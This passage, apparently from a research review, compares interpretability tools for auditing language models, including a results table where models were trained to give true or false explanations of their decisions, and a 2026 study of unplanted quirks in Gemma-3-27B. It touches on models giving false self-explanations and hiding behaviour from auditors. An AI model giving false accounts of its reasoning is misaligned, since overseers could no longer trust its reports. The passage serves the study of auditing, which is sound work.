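$\text{Acc}^*$ is the best achievable accuracy, $D$ the ten decisions, $V$ the model's explanation and $W$ the tool's output. The term $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about the decision $Y$ on a new case $X$ beyond what $D$ and $V$ reveal. If a truthful explanation reveals the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no internal tool can help.

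| Further information | No training in explanation | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model was the best method when its answers were true. Otherwise the gradient-based methods did better, especially relevance patching, a refinement that assigns relevance scores to each fact. Plain gradients led by under three points, and each figure has a margin of error of about two points either way, so their lead is less certain. Gradients helped because they tracked whether a fact affected the decision. The autoencoder's scores were no better than chance at separating the facts in the rule from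 the rest. An auditor doesn't know in advance whether the model's answers will be true.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd model behaviours that nobody had planted. In one, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called `randomNum(max, min)` and gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

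They then tested whether internal tools help predict the effect of such edits. An AI agent read the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use sparse autoencoders or one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of the three tools improved the predictions for either model in the main test, and this held for agents from three companies. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour had a description, from one of the tools, that explicitly linked the two as cause and effect.

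This test differs from the audits in the origin of the behaviour and in what the agents had to find. An auditor has to discover a behaviour that the model hides, but here the conversation already showed the behaviour and the agents only had to find its cause. The tools could therefore still be useful for discovery. The researchers also barred the agents from changing the prompt or the activations, because otherwise the agents would simply have run the experiment. A developer can make such changes, and a complete investigation, with 5 to 15 edits, costs one or two dollars.
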